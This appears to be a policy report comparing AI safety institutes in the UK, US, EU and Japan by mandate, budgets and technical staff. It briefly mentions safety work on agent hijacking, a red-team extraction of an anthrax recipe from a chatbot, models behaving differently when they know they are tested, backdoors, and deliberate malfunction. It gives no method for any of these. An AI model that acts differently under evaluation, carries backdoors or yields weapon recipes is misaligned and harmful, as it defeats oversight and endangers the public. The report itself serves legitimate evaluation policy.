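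Work of this kind is hard to classify. The hijacking system is a safety test regardless of why testers run it, since it measures a weakness that could hurt users, and they can use it on any model. The center's study of whether models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeat Communist Party narratives takes some of the same skills, but doesn't measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An analyst who counts both as "evaluations" will overstate how much safety work the US institute does. The adoption work creates a similar problem. NIST planned meetings about barriers to AI in healthcare, finance and education. The meetings were meant to produce a list of evaluation projects for the center, which would probably need the same evaluators.

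#### Reporting to the White House

By October 2026 the center had become CAISSI, whose name includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

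Critics worry that the administration could politicize decisions on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that the center's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would include nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others replied that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's allocation is only $10 million a year.

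Both sides could be right, because money would let the center do more, while political control would make its reports harder to trust. The critics are warning of a risk and point to no known case of a changed finding. But outsiders now have little chance of spotting one, since the center has stopped publishing its research. If it published its methods and results, other testers could rerun some of the tests and check its conclusions.

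The British institute is also close to its head of government, so closeness alone can't be the objection. But the British arrangements are on the record. Kyle set out the new remit in a dated letter and placed a copy in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, and Leung's two roles appeared in a press release. An analyst can split a series of British figures at February 2025 and cite a document to explain why. An informal instruction known only from anonymous sources is much harder to adjust for, because it has no clear date or content.

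### What a US law would change

An administration can easily rename the center and redirect its work because no act of Congress defines it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, put forward two proposals in June 2026 that would change that.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the narrower bill on 25 June. It would put the center into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since authorization only permits spending.

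The broader proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would give the center 27 duties, from evaluating American and foreign models to listing occupations that need AI training. The center would also license private organizations to audit AI developers, and could refer problems to the attorney general. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years and let it charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers. The fees would make the center depend less on Congress and more on the companies whose models it examines.

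Had the draft been law during the events of 2026, the Commerce Department could not have renamed the center by itself, because the draft fixes the name. It could still have removed a director, because the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the section on the center sets no term of office or conditions for dismissal. The draft would also give the director a formal channel for sending assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but it would not forbid informal instructions.

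The draft would require the center to publish security tools, guidelines and periodic summaries of the audits, with whatever redactions the director thought necessary. The center would not have to publish its own evaluations of models, and it could release information from a company only with that company's consent. The whole section would expire three years after becoming law, which would put the center's future in doubt again.

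The draft would help most with measurement. Every year the director would have to send two congressional committees the center's budget, its goals, the metrics for judging its work, and an assessment of its staffing gaps. If Congress published these reports, analysts could follow changes in the center's priorities without relying on leaks.

Neither proposal appears to have reached a full House vote by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

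### Signs of a stable and independent mandate

An outsider can get a rough idea of whether an institute's mandate is stable and independent by checking four things. The first is whether a law names the institute and its duties, which makes quiet changes harder. The second is whether the institute's head has a fixed term and can be dismissed only for stated reasons. The third is who decides what the institute publishes, and the best evidence on this is whether it has ever published something unwelcome to its own government. The fourth is the share of staff time spent on safety testing, which shows whether the institute's work matches its written mandate.

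The table applies these signs to the UK and US institutes and to the EU AI Office, which has the strongest legal basis of the three.

| Sign | UK | US | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No law of its own; ministers set the remit | No law of its own; bills pending | The AI Act gives it a role in enforcement |
| Head | No term fixed by law | Acting director, who also runs NIST | A Commission official, whom the Commission can move |
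| Publication | Publishes under its own name, without a legal guarantee | Had stopped publishing by November 2026 | The Commission decides |
| Share of work on safety testing | Probably high; exact share unknown | Unknown; testing competes with adoption and tracking China | Diluted by enforcement and promotion, except in the safety unit |

A legal basis is not enough to make an institute independent. The EU office's duties are much more stable than those of the other two, because changing the AI Act takes new European legislation. But the office is part of the European Commission, a political body, so it is not independent in the sense the American critics have in mind. The UK institute has almost no formal protection, yet it has the best publishing record so far. Its publishing depends on the goodwill of ministers, and a new government could end it quickly.

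The table contains facts rather than grades because grades depend heavily on who gives them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates several AI oversight arrangements, including the UK institute, on six questions, using a scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgments and that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. One of the six questions, whether an arrangement can survive the failure of a single part, would still be a useful addition to the table. One request from a foreign government ended the UK institute's early access, a vulnerability that an assessment of its independence from British ministers would miss.

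A team under political pressure may still be able to run an excellent test, so a lack of independence should not automatically lower an institute's score for capacity. Independence matters most when other governments rely on the institute's results. A government that wants to act on another country's results should ask for the test method and the full record of attempts as well as the conclusion, and for more of this material when the institute has less control over what it publishes.

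## Budgets

In May 2026 The New York Times compared the UK institute's £360 million (about $480 million) with the roughly $10 million that the US center would receive that year, a ratio of 48 to 1. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. The ratios differ because the Times compared several years of UK funding with one year of US funding, while the AP compared annual budgets.

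To compare budgets across countries, an analyst has to find the period each sum covers and check whether the government has only announced the money or has also approved and spent it. The analyst then subtracts any money the institute passes on to others and records non-cash support separately before converting currencies. The British and American figures show how much each step can change the result.

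### The period

The best official figure for the UK institute comes from the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which hosted it until 2026. DSIT (2026) lists £240 million for the institute within a research settlement for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October 2026, converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million, about eight times $10 million, which matches the Associated Press ratio.

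The same £240 million appears inside larger totals. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* article counts it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Highways Magazine says covers the same four years. DSIT also counts it in its £58.5 billion research budget, which is part of £86 billion across government. Anyone who adds up the announcements could count the institute's money three or four times.

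The source of the £360 million is less clear, because The New York Times gave no period or breakdown. One guess is that it combines the £240 million settlement with £120 million for earlier years, and so covers the institute's early days to 2030. No reading of the British figures makes £360 million a single year's budget.

HM Treasury then promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. This brings the settlement to £360 million, but the newspaper had already printed a figure of £360 million five months earlier. The announcement does not state what period the institute's money covers, although it lists a different item, research on AI and jobs, as £10 million "per year".

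The comparison with the US center depends heavily on the period the extra money covers, which is not given. If the institute gets the money evenly over the four years of the settlement, its budget rises to £90 million a year, about 12 times the US center's $10 million. If the money starts in April 2027 and covers the three remaining years, the budget in those years is £100 million and the ratio is about 13 to 1. If the institute had to spend it all in one year, the ratio for that year would be 24 to 1. The first two readings are more plausible, since a research body would struggle to triple its spending and then cut it back. The Associated Press published its ratio two weeks after the announcement but seems to have left out the new money.

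### Announced, voted and spent

Government money goes through several stages, and officials quote figures from all of them. In the US, the president requests a sum, Congress appropriates one, and the agency spends it. In the UK, a spending review sets plans for several years. Parliament then votes a main estimate for each year and a supplementary estimate near the year's end, and the accounts later report the outturn, which is what the department spent. The OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard guide to research statistics, recommends using spending reported by the bodies that do the research over budget figures, which record what a government intended to spend.

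#### Three figures for the US center

The $10 million comes from the statement that accompanied the spending law for fiscal year 2026. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement directed "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST and "up to" $10 million to expanding NIST's AI work through the center. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the center less and still complied.

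People tend to drop the words "up to" when they repeat the $10 million figure. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money. Their letter (ARI 2026) describes the $10 million as "allocated" to the center.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and policy officials, gives a third figure for the center's 2026 starting level, $11.0 million, and puts the 2027 request at $28.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts all of the agency's AI work at $56.0 million in 2026. Both 2026 figures are $1 million above those in the statement from Congress. The $56 million is consistent with the statement's floor of $55 million, but the slides don't explain why the center is above its ceiling of $10 million. Perhaps the $10 million was for expansion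 on top of a small existing budget.

Of the three figures, $11.0 million is the best for comparisons with the UK institute because it is the agency's own figure for the center. It slightly lowers the ratio of the British budget to the American one, to 7.3 to 1. The $55 million figure is wrong for this comparison because about $45 million of it pays for NIST's AI work outside the center. Using the whole sum would make the British budget look only about one and a half times as large as the American one.

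#### The 2027 request

The request would raise the center's budget by $17.0 million. NIST's total for AI would rise by the same amount, to $73.0 million, so the rest of its AI work would stay at $45 million. Of the increase, $16.05 million is new program money that would pay for 34 more positions, and the other $0.95 million would mostly cover inflation. AI was the only program for which NIST requested an increase. The agency's total budget would fall by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

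With $28 million, the center would have a little over a third of the UK institute's £60 million a year. If the UK institute's budget is actually £90 million, it would be 4.3 times the center's. The UK fiscal year runs from April to March and the US fiscal year from October to September, so the UK's 2026–27 covers half of US fiscal year 2026 and half of 2027. If Congress granted the full request, the center's budget over those 12 months would average $19.5 million, and the UK institute's £60 million would be about four times that.

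Congress does not appear to have settled the 2027 figure by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill in May. Gates and Szakal report that the House would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested, but their slides have no House figure for the center. When Congress misses the deadline, agencies usually run on stopgap funding at about the previous year's level, so $11 million is a safer assumption than $28 million until a bill passes.

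A president's budget request is a poor guide to what Congress will approve. For 2026 the president proposed cutting science agencies' budgets by 24% to 57%, according to Federal Budget IQ, and Congress rejected most of the cuts. The House bill for 2027 restores $175 million for a manufacturing program that the president wanted to abolish. Congress could be as generous to the center, but it could also decide that more than doubling a small office's budget in one year is too fast.

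#### Looking for the UK institute's spending

The British accounts are less helpful than the American ones. DSIT's chart of its 2025–26 spending has separate entries for bodies as small as UK Shared Business Services (£10 million), but none for the AI Security Institute. The institute was a directorate of the department, not a separate legal body, so its spending is included in a broader line.

DSIT (2026), a February 2026 memorandum to Parliament on the revised budget, placed AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and two regulators. The department requested £346.7 million for that line in 2025–26. The outturn was £198 million, or about £243 million with the two regulators, which the annual report lists separately. Even the larger figure is 30% below a budget that the department had revised less than two months before the year ended. This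 gap is a good reason not to treat a voted budget as money spent, but it is not evidence that the institute underspent, because the two documents may define the budget line differently and the shortfall could all be in broadband.

The £240 million is part of DSIT's research budget. DSIT's capital budget includes research and development as well as broadband networks, so the salaries of people who test AI models may count as capital spending rather than running costs.

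The AI Security Institute's website gives a slightly different figure, £66 million "per financial year". If that was the institute's budget before April 2026, the new settlement cut it by an average of 9%, which the October money has since reversed. But the website doesn't give a year for the figure, and the settlement's £60 million is an average, so annual funding may start lower and rise. With £66 million and $11.0 million, the ratio is 8 to 1 again.

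Later accounts will be hard to compare with these because the institute is changing departments. Computer Weekly reported that a minister said in July 2026 that it would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the government's page for the AI Security Institute now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. When a cyber team moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2025, DSIT recalculated the previous year's totals to include it. The Cabinet Office may do the same, but that would help only if it listed the institute's spending separately. For now, the £60 million a year is a planned figure, and the department's main spending lines don't show what the institute actually spends each year.

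### In-house and pass-through spending

The Frascati Manual divides research spending into "intramural" and "extramural". Intramural spending pays for research that an organization carries out itself, whoever supplied the money. Extramural spending pays other organizations to do research. For institutes, plainer terms are in-house and pass-through spending.

Whether spending is in-house or pass-through depends on who does the research, which may differ from who receives the payment. If the UK institute paid the security firm SpecterOps for its help with Zero Energy, the fee would normally be in-house spending, because the firm was supporting a test that the institute designed and ran. A grant to a university for its own project is pass-through spending. The distinction also prevents double counting, since a national total that includes both the institute's grant and the university's research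 budget counts that money twice.

The UK institute's Challenge Fund is worth £5 million and offers grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's Alignment Project is worth £15 million, but some of that comes from other backers. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and several philanthropic bodies among them.

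These figures set a rough limit on the adjustment. If the British institute had supplied all £20 million and paid it out in a single year, a third of a £60 million budget would have gone to other people's research, leaving £40 million. A more realistic case is £10 million a year over two years, which leaves £50 million, or $67 million, about 6 times the US center's $11.0 million. The American figure should be adjusted the same way, but NIST doesn't separate the center's own work from any research it pays others to do. If the center spends even $1 million on outside research, the ratio goes back up to nearly 7 to 1.

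Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, and part of that goes to CIFAR, which funds researchers elsewhere. The full amount is a fair measure of what Canada spends on AI safety through its institute, but it overstates what the institute itself could spend on testing models.

### Help that is not cash

Governments and companies also support institutes with computing time, seconded staff, office space and free use of models. Leaving this support out understates some institutes' resources, but adding it at face value can distort comparisons more. In an extreme example from the October package, the UK is to set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the institute, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting the credits in full would triple the lab's budget.

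Credits are worth less than the same sum in cash. The lab can't use them to pay biologists or buy equipment. "Up to" again means the figure is a maximum, and a lab that needs only half the credits gains nothing from the rest. Companies also value credits at the price they charge customers, though supplying spare computing capacity may cost them far less. If a body that tests models relied on credits, its budget would also depend partly on the companies it was testing.

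It is better to list in-kind support next to the cash, in its own units, and to add its monetary value to the budget only where the institute would otherwise have paid for the same thing. This support includes the UK institute's priority access to national supercomputers and the free help that the US center gets from other agencies on its national security taskforce. The 8 to 1 ratio excludes both, and nobody has published enough to show which way including them would move it.

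### Exchange rates and prices

A market exchange rate shows how many dollars a budget would buy. A purchasing-power rate adjusts for local prices, so that the same converted sum buys about the same goods in each country. The OECD's recent purchasing-power rates for the UK are about £0.68 to the dollar. At that rate, £60 million is worth about $88 million, compared with $80.5 million at the market rate, and its ratio to $11.0 million rises from 7.3 to 8.

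Neither rate is quite right for an AI institute. Most staff earn local salaries and pay local rents, which favors the purchasing-power rate, but cloud computing and model usage have world prices, usually in dollars, which favors the market exchange rate. The two results are therefore best read as a range. For the UK the range is narrow, and uncertainty about what period the extra £120 million covers matters far more. For India, where local prices are much lower, a purchasing-power rate would make a budget look about four times as large, and the choice of rate could determine whether its institute seemed well funded.

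A budget's share of GDP is a reasonable measure of how much priority a government gives its institute's work. The UK's £60 million is about £20 for every £1 million of national income, while the US center gets about 35 cents for every $1 million, so the British share is nearly 60 times as large. But share of GDP is a bad measure of capacity. A cyber range costs about the same to build in a large economy as in a small one, so a small country could spend the largest share of GDP in the world on its institute and still be unable to afford a good one.

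### The other institutes

The period a budget covers can easily change a ranking, as an early comparison shows. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* ranked the US, with at most $10 million, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore in total funding announced. The think tank conceded that annual figures would move the US from last place to "middling at best". The EU had given no duration for its "initial budget", so the think tank assumed five years. If the budget covered two years instead, the EU's annual figure would be two and a half times as high.

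Australia's funding is also hard to convert to an annual budget. The government announced A$29.9 million for its institute. Australian budgets usually present spending over four years, and if that period applies here, the institute would receive about A$7.5 million a year. Over two years, it would receive about A$15 million a year.

The table converts currencies at US$1.34 to the pound and US$0.70 to both the Canadian and the Australian dollar. The purchasing-power column uses approximate rates of £0.68, C$1.20 and A$1.40 to the US dollar. The table rounds GDP to £3 trillion, $31 trillion, C$3.2 trillion and A$2.8 trillion. Only the UK and US rows are precise enough for more than one significant digit. All the budget figures are planned amounts, and they include pass-through spending because most governments don't report it separately.

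| Institute | Raw figure | Per year | US$ million, market rate | US$ million, purchasing power | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, original settlement | £240m over four years | £60m | 81 | 88 | £20 |
| UK, with October money spread over the same years (assumed) | £360m over four years | £90m | 121 | 132 | £30 |
| US, 2026 | "Up to" $10m; $11.0m according to NIST | $10–11m | 10–11 | 10–11 | $0.3–0.4 |
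| US, 2027 request | $28.0m for one year | $28m | 28 | 28 | $0.9 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years, part of it to CIFAR | C$10m | 7 | 8 | C$3 |
| Australia | A$29.9m, period assumed to be four years | A$7.5m | 5 | 5 | A$3 |
| Singapore | 2022 grant, from before the safety role | Not established | – | – | – |
| Japan | Not established | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | Not established | – | – | – | – |
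| EU AI Office | No established figure for the safety unit | – | – | – | – |

Even a published total would be hard to interpret for the bodies in the last four rows, because they share staff and equipment with hosts or partners or, in the EU's case, belong to a regulator. The useful figure for them would be the cost of the people and equipment assigned to testing, whichever organization pays.

### What money can and cannot buy

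Most of the cost of testing a model is in employing people who can design a range, and in the months they spend building it. Running the tests is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 in model usage, so the 12 runs together cost roughly $2,000. The US center's annual budget is about 5,000 times that. Cost per model tested is also a poor guide. DSIT says that the UK institute has tested more than 30 models. If the institute had spent £60 million a year from its founding to March 2026, that would come to just under £5 million a model, but almost none of the money would have gone on running the tests.

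The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is better evidence that cooperation helps than that testing is cheap. The US center, with about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, shared the credit for a result that came out a week after the model's release. But one of the main tests was The Last Ones, a cyber range that the UK institute was already using, so the center benefited from it without having to build one.

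The center's safety reports are a clearer example of output changing for reasons other than money. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing them. Nobody has reported a cut in the center's funding, and its allocation in November was still $10 million. By then OpenAI had called on policymakers to give the center more money and support. More money might let the center test more models, but it wouldn't necessarily lead it to resume publishing the reports.

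An institute's budget does not guarantee it access to models. The UK institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Another government with the same budget but no access could not have done that. The UK institute itself lost early access to new models for 17 days in the autumn, despite its budget.

All of this weakens the link between a budget and any particular result. A budget is a better guide to how many things an institute can do at once and how long it can keep doing them. In the same year, the UK institute built a new cyber range, attacked the safeguards of chatbots and studied whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. An institute with an eighth of the money would probably have to choose among such projects, and the US center also has to pay for its work on AI adoption and Chinese competition. Tests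 also become too easy as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten Zero Energy, so the institute will need a harder range, and paying for it is much easier with a budget that runs to 2030 than with one that Congress sets each year.

Budgets are therefore most useful for telling apart institutes of very different sizes. With a gap of seven or eight to one, the UK remains far ahead at any reasonable exchange rate, even after subtracting its grants. Gaps of less than about two to one are too small to interpret, because a wrong guess about the period a budget covers can create or remove them. The American, Canadian and Australian budgets are too close for the table to show which of the three institutes has the most money for testing.

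## Technical staff

Most of the money for testing is spent on people, so the number of staff who design and build the tests should be a better guide to capacity than the budget. But published counts rarely come with an explanation of who is included. Figures from 2025 and 2026 for the UK institute range from 100 to 250 people, and most of the difference is probably due to who was counted.

### Who counts as staff

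A government could accurately report the size of its institute as a headcount, as full-time equivalents (FTE) or as the number of technical staff. Suppose an institute has 40 full-time employees, 10 half-time researchers, 6 full-time secondees (officials on loan from other departments) and 4 contractors who each work for three months of the year. The headcount, which includes everyone who worked there during the year, is 60. FTE counts people by working time, so the total is 52: 40 for the full-time employees, 5 for the half-time researchers, 6 for the secondees and 1 for the contractors. If only 25 of the 60 can design or run a test, the institute has 25 technical staff.

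Real institutes also mix employment arrangements. At the AI Security Institute, benefits may differ for people on secondments and consulting contracts, according to its careers page. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists several ways for experts to join the US center's work, including federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements. A guest researcher could spend a year running tests without appearing in a count of federal employees.

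"Technical" is also a loose term. In November 2026, the UK institute was advertising for a workplace technology engineer in its business operations team. The job is technical by any ordinary standard, but the engineer would improve how the institute runs rather than test models.

### The latest figures

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the UK AI Security Institute had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Japan's Cabinet Office, using information from September 2025, lists the UK institute as having more than 200 staff, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300. The institute's website advertises "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. That page is undated, but it names Adam Beaumont as interim director, so it was written before Henry de Zoete took over. Yet in May 2026 The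 New York Times wrote that the institute had "roughly 100 employees".

The newspaper's figure most likely covers only the technical staff. If it covered everyone, the institute would have no non-technical staff and would have lost more than half its people in nine months. The budget of £60 million a year also fits the larger total of 250 people better. That comes to £240,000 per person, which is plausible for a body that also pays for computing and grants. With 100 people, it would be £600,000 per person, about four times the top salary for most staff.

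For the US center, the Cabinet Office has only a 2024 figure of about 30 staff, with a target of 80. If that still holds, the UK institute has about eight times as many people in total, which is close to the ratio of their budgets. The American figure may include administrators, so comparing it with the UK's 90 technical staff, a ratio of three to one, could understate the gap in technical staff. The figure also predates this year's departures. The 34 new positions in the 2027 budget request would roughly double the center's staff if it still has about 30 people.

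The EU AI Office's total headcount reveals little about how many of its staff do testing. The European Commission describes an office of more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. In 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Forkast, a trade publication, puts the whole office at roughly 165, but without a matching figure for the safety unit, it is unclear whether the additional staff do any testing.

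| Body | Staff | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | About 250 | August 2025 | Everyone |
| UK institute | More than 100 | Before September 2026 | Technical staff |
| US center | About 30 | 2024 | Unclear |
| Japan's institute | 31 | April 2026 | Everyone, including people who also hold posts elsewhere |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | More than 40 | 2026, before August | Everyone in the unit, most with technical backgrounds |

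The table does not cover South Korea, Canada, Singapore or Australia. Staff figures for the Korean and Singaporean institutes would have to be in full-time equivalents to be very useful, because their researchers may split their time between the institute and its host.

On these numbers, the UK has the largest technical team by a wide margin. The EU's safety unit probably has the second largest, but some of its staff may spend their time on enforcement. None of the figures is in full-time equivalents, and converting them would probably reduce Japan's 31 the most.

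### Specialisms

A team of 40 may be unable to run a test that a team of 10 runs well, because the work needs several kinds of expert who can't easily replace one another. Every test needs machine learning engineers to connect the model to the tools it will use, run it many times, and check whether the model or the software caused a failure. Cyber specialists build the networks that a model has to attack, and even the UK institute needed an outside firm's help to build one such network, Zero Energy.

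Institutes also need biologists and chemists to judge whether a model's dangerous answers are correct. When the UK red team got a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot, it still had to find out whether the recipe would work. A chatbot can produce a confidently worded recipe with a mistake that makes it fail, and an engineer would not notice. An institute without biologists can measure how often a model refuses dangerous questions, but not how much its answers would help somebody trying to make a weapon.

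Statisticians are the easiest technical staff to leave out, because a test will run without one. Suppose one model breaks into a network 30% of the time and another 50%. By the standard formula, testers need about 93 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual confidence level. A team that made ten attempts with each could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 93 attempts would cost about $16,000, so an institute could often afford enough attempts if someone on the team knew how many were needed.

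In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, grouped by team. The teams correspond closely to these specialisms: cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence, alignment, red teaming and core technology. At least four openings were invitations to express interest, so the list is a better guide to how the institute organizes its work than to how many vacancies it had.

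Japan provides the clearest example of how a staffing gap limits an institute's work. The Cabinet Office reported in April 2026 that the Japanese institute did not check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) or test whether a model would malfunction on purpose or steer its users' opinions. The office blamed a shortage of people and money.

In response, the government plans to expand the institute to 60 people in fiscal year 2026 and 100 by fiscal year 2028, which is still half of what the prime minister asked for. Some of the new staff will be secondees, and the Cabinet Office was arranging 13. Five would work on data quality, certification, and guidelines for industries such as healthcare and finance. Three would handle administration, one international liaison, and one a survey of how people misuse AI. Only three would work on AI security and national security.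 If all 13 arrived, headcount would rise by 42%, but the number of people able to look for a backdoor might not rise at all. The institute is also hiring researchers and engineers directly, and their number will be a much better sign of progress than total headcount.

The EU's safety unit has a different imbalance. Virkkunen said its technical staff came particularly from cybersecurity. She was answering a question prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, so she had a reason to stress that field, and the unit may well have biologists too. But increasing a unit from 20 cyber specialists to 40 would not make it better at testing for biological weapons.

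Comparisons between institutes are more useful when they count the specialists in each field separately instead of adding them up. Going from no biologists to two adds more capacity than going from ten to twelve. An institute with only one expert in a field loses the ability to run a whole class of tests when that person resigns.

### Pay and hiring rules

Pay affects which specialists an institute can attract, and governments publish it more readily than the makeup of their teams. According to The New York Times, staff at the UK institute below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", and the institute adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary alone. If £70,000 of a £145,000 package were base salary, the pension contribution would add about £20,000.

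Transformer found that recent EU AI Office job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than the difference in salary. In the US, the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the British ceiling. The schedule is only a rough guide to pay at the US center, because NIST has its own pay bands and federal agencies can use special authorities to hire some experts faster or pay them more.

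These gaps are small compared with the gap to industry. Transformer notes that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily make more money in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). No government is likely to match a salary of $1 million, so an institute has to recruit people who will accept a large pay cut. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, went there after Harvard instead of to a technology company in San Francisco.

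Governments now face more competition for people like Davies. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* advertises alignment research jobs at a new nonprofit, with pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but without the equity that the leading AI companies offer. People who want to work on AI safety and don't need an industry salary can now choose between a government and a well-funded nonprofit with fewer rules.

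Hiring rules may explain more of the difference between institutes than pay does. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. The European Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens, and people who follow its hiring told Transformer there was also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The AI Office could not have hired Davies, an American, unless he also had an EU passport. The office's hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 its safety unit still had no head, and applications to be its lead scientific adviser had closed in December 2024.

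Some jobs at the British institute require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. A count of technical staff would include a newly arrived American from the first day, but that person may have to wait years to work on the most secret material, even though they can already test a chatbot's safeguards.

In December 2025 a committee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed letting the country's AI safety institute pay experts more than civil servants earn, and more flexibly. If the government adopts this, the change may matter more for the institute's testing than reaching 60 people on time.

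### Turnover

Headcount can stay the same despite high turnover. If Northland, the imaginary institute with 50 technical staff, loses 15 of them in a year and hires 15 others, its headcount is still 50, but its retention rate is 70%. The new staff then need time to learn the tests. The British figures are compatible with almost any retention rate, because growth from about 90 technical staff to more than 100 could mean that ten people joined and nobody left, or that 50 joined and 40 left.

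At the US center, turnover has been most visible among its directors. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the center's director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months and that officials confirmed his departure on 20 July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The Cabinet Office had listed Austin Mayron as head on 7 April, so at least three people led the center in under four months.

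The center's testers evidently kept working, since its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK came out on 23 July, three days after Fall's departure was confirmed. Losing a director is more likely to damage the center's hiring, relations with developers and decisions about what to publish than its testing.

Departures among senior staff may be more serious in such a small team. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials under Kratsios and the national cyber director. That would be a tenth of the staff if the center still has about 30. The center would lose little technical capacity if they continued to direct its tests, but the loss could be large if they became policy advisers, and a headcount might not reflect it.

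The UK institute has also lost several leaders. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join it and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he accepted the job in December 2023, started the following April, and was leaving for family reasons to set up a nonprofit in California. Researchers from the institute's alignment team are joining him, according to *Sequent*, the announcement of a new research organization. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She is also a part-time fellow at Stanford, so a headcount that still includes her overstates her working time.

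The departures from the alignment team probably did more harm to the institute's research on making AI systems behave as intended than to its cyber testing. The cyber team published its Zero Energy results for two new OpenAI models after Leung and Irving had left their posts. A retention rate for each specialism would be far more informative than an overall rate, which would not show this difference.

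Some turnover is deliberate. Kratsios wants experts to come to the US center for "tours of duty", some of the UK institute's staff use the same phrase, and Japan's secondees are meant to stay for one or two years. Short stays make a large pay cut easier to accept, and they bring in people with recent experience of how companies build models. But Zero Energy took five months to build, about a fifth of a two-year stay. An institute that depends on short-term staff needs enough permanent staff to maintain what they build.

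### AI agents and the value of a headcount

AI agents can now do much of the programming that used to occupy a testing team, so the number of engineers is a weaker guide to how much work the team finishes. *Sequent*'s founders, who include former institute staff, are investing heavily in automation but still aim to have 40 to 80 FTE within two years. They argue that a good theory helps researchers decide which lines of automated work are promising, so they evidently expect human judgment to remain scarce.

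If they are right, the same probably applies to testing. An agent could write a hundred questions about dangerous chemistry in an afternoon, but a chemist would still have to check that the questions measure something that matters. A count of engineers would then lose its value as a measure sooner than a count of chemists. Two institutes with 30 engineers each could also differ greatly in output if only one could afford to run agents all day, or if secrecy rules kept one from using a company's model on confidential work. An analyst should record the budget for running agents and any such rules next to the headcount.

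## Access to models

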